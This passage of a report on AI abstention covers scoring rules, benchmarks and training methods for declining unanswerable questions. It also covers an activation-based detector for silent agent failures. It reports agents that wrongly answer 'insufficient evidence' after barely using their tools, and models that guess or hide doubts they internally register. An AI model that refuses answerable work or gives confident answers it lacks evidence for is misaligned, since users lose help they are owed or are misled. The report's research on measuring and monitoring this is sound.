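| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

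Training with black images taught the model to decline questions about black images and almost no others. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about correct images did not help much either. The model needed examples in which the image itself was wrong.

A wrong image of the same kind as the right one remains the hardest case, and some of these errors cannot be detected from the image and question alone. If a hospital's software attaches another patient's X-ray to the question "Is there a fracture?", the question fits that X-ray as well as the correct one. To detect the error, the model would need other evidence, such as the patient's name on each file.

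### Scores that reward guessing

Developers can also train a model to decline by changing how they score its answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs c points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p).

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so answering is worthwhile above 50% when c = 1 and above 80% when c = 4.

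Plain accuracy corresponds to c = 0, with no penalty for wrong answers, so answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Suppose a model can reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and each of the other 400 has four options. It scores 600 if it declines those 400 and about 700 if it guesses, since about 100 of the guesses will be right. With c = 4, guessing would score about 700 − 4 × 300 = −500, and declining would still score 600.

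The stopping threshold from the first section follows the same rule with c = 199, because going ahead there risks a loss of 995 for a gain of 5.

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model assigns a 90% probability to answers that are correct only 70% of the time, each answer loses half a point on average when c = 4.

Training that rewards only correct answers may make models worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were barely better than smaller ones at declining such questions.

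The researchers also compared two models before and after extra training in step-by-step reasoning. After the training, the models declined to answer 24% less often on average, even though one of them had become more accurate on mathematics and science questions. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Instructions on when to decline helped the models both with and without the extra training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models often fail to report that a problem is unsolvable, even though their internal processing registers it.

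The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, but current models still differ widely in how much they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The firm revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it could not answer correctly.

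On one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 67% of questions correct. Its main score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 43, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. When it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 73% of the time. The lowest such rate on that leaderboard, 1%, belonged to a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate does not mean that a model knows much.

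The main score uses a penalty of c = 1. With c = 4, Claude Fable 5.1's answers would score 67 − 4 × 24 = −29, which is lower than the zero it would get for declining every question. A model that knew about the higher penalty might answer fewer questions, so this score does not predict how Claude Fable 5.1 would do on a stricter test.

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model remembers facts, using questions without images. A model that rarely guesses about facts could still describe an image it never received.

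### Declining too often

A model can avoid every unsupported answer by never answering, so a test of abstention also needs questions that have answers. *Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and *precision* is the share of its refusals that are justified. If a model declines 90 of 100 unanswerable questions and 60 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 90%, but its precision is 60% because only 90 of its 150 refusals are justified.

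*Dr. No* (2026) uses another measure, *dual accuracy*. Each answerable question is paired with an unanswerable one, and the model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and declines to answer the second. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

The training method of Ahmed and colleagues made one model decline more questions that it could have answered. When the model was given the correct image, its refusal rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four training runs with different random seeds (range 3.5% to 25%). Developers can reduce refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one case, this cut unnecessary refusals from 29% to 10% but raised answers without valid evidence from 6% to 10%.

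Some of the strongest current models also decline too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about how land changed over four decades of satellite images. The agents could use software tools to retrieve and view the images, and could always answer "insufficient evidence". The table shows how often they gave that answer when it was correct, and how often they gave it when the correct answer was recognizable in the images.

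| Model | Correctly declined, out of 36 runs | Wrongly declined, out of 219 recognition runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0% |

The 36 runs cover only 12 questions, so small differences in that column mean little. But the wrong refusals of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol follow a clear pattern. These agents typically reported that the evidence was insufficient after using tools two or three times, mostly without viewing an image, although doing so was easy and safe. When they did answer such questions, they used tools five to ten times.

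### Agents whose observations come from software

When an AI agent books flights or edits files, its observations are the outputs of software tools, and it can fail without any sign of trouble in them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define a *silent failure* as a run in which the agent misses its goal but produces no error or crash. The agent may have done something harmful, or stopped too early with a polite closing message.

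In SILENT-Bench, a collection of such failures, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Success depends on the final state of the company's database, regardless of what the agent tells the customer. Only 64 of the main test's 660 runs succeeded, because the agent was a fairly weak open model.

Their detector reads the agent's activations just before each action. Let h be these activations at step t, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of each activation in successful runs. The score of a step is

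z(t) = ‖(h(t) − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where d is the number of activations. This is similar to the Mahalanobis distance used for the lunar lander, but it ignores correlations between variables. A run's score is the highest score of any of its steps. The alarm threshold comes from successful runs only, as with the conformal thresholds for robots, so the method needs no examples of failure.

The table compares the detector's AUROC with those of simpler methods.

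| Signal | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Difference between the text and that of successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Another language model's verdict | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

For the airline, counting the agent's steps detected failures almost as well as reading its activations, because failing agents worked longer before they gave up. When the researchers removed the part of the activation score that transcript length could explain, its AUROC for all runs fell from 0.787 to 0.679. A separate comparison excluded failures with a tool error, and the AUROC there was 0.624, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.72. The remaining failures have the least visible evidence, and the detector is not much better than guessing on them.

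A simple rule did even better at a related task, naming the step at which a run went wrong. On three of the test sets, always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time, more often than any method that read the run. Most of the agents had given up, and the researchers labeled the point of giving up as the decisive step. They replayed 596 failures and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66.

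The detector's alarms would also be mostly false where failures are rare. At a 10% false-alarm rate, its alarms would be correct 25% of the time if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% of the time if 1% failed. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, it would catch roughly 63 failures and wrongly flag 990 successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

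Activations cannot contain more evidence about the outside world than the inputs that produced them. They can help when a model registers a problem but leaves it out of its reply, as He and Chen found for unanswerable questions, but not when the tools report nothing unusual. If a booking tool replies "canceled" to every valid cancellation request, even when the database rejects the change, the agent has the same inputs and activations whether or not the cancellation worked. The operators who relied on the valve light at Three Mile Island were in a similar position. The agent can find out whether the cancellation worked by looking up the booking afterward, if the lookup reads the real database.

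### Dangers that nobody removed on purpose

Most abstention training uses evidence that researchers deliberately removed or replaced. The results are mixed on whether this prepares a model for other gaps.

Some of what the models learned transfers to cases outside their training. Ahmed and colleagues retrained a model ten times, each time leaving out one subject, such as chest X-rays. On the missing subjects, it answered without valid evidence 9.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a model trained on all ten. A model trained with the same method, but not trained to decline blurred images, still declined more often as the researchers blurred a correct image, with refusals rising from 22% to 75%.

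Models had more trouble with other kinds of missing evidence. He and Chen trained a small model to decide whether to answer before writing its reply, which raised the share of correct decisions on their own photographs from 57% to 86%. On two other tests that include unanswerable questions, the same model decided correctly 57% and 55% of the time. Always answering would have scored 51% on the first test, and always declining would have scored 54% on the second. The model scored about 65% on the first test when given that test's own prompts.

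Even the format of the data can affect whether a model declines to answer when the evidence is missing. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) removed the part of a light spectrum that contained the answer. The model Luna, set to reason only briefly, declined in all 16 examples when the table listed wavelengths in nanometers, but in none of the 16 when it gave the same information as energies in electronvolts. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

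Transfer is poor partly because editing leaves traces. He and Chen examined one test whose creators had blanked out table cells to make questions unanswerable. A simple classifier could identify the unanswerable questions with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. A model trained on such data may learn to recognize blank cells instead of missing evidence. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) avoids this by using videos that naturally show a scene but not the answer.

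Natural gaps are still easier to notice than the hidden dangers in this report, because the question points to what is missing. A model asked to read a number on a distant billboard can check whether it is legible. A picture of an oximeter's screen clearly shows 96%, and the question doesn't mention carbon monoxide. Only 16 of the 926 unanswerable questions that He and Chen collected required information that no photograph could contain.

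Language models have one advantage over the detectors in earlier sections because their training text can include descriptions of how instruments fail. A designer could routinely ask a model what a sensor cannot show before relying on its reading. Results from He and Chen suggest that asking could help a great deal but could also make some models reject good evidence.

Training can also teach a model that an ordinary reading is risky, if the scores depend on what happened later. Suppose a model sees many patients with oximeter readings of 96%, and blood tests show that 2% of them have carbon monoxide poisoning. The answer "not poisoned" is correct 98% of the time. With c = 4, the model should give that answer for every patient, because 98% is above the 80% threshold. With c = 199, the threshold is 99.5%, so the model should decline every time and request a blood test.
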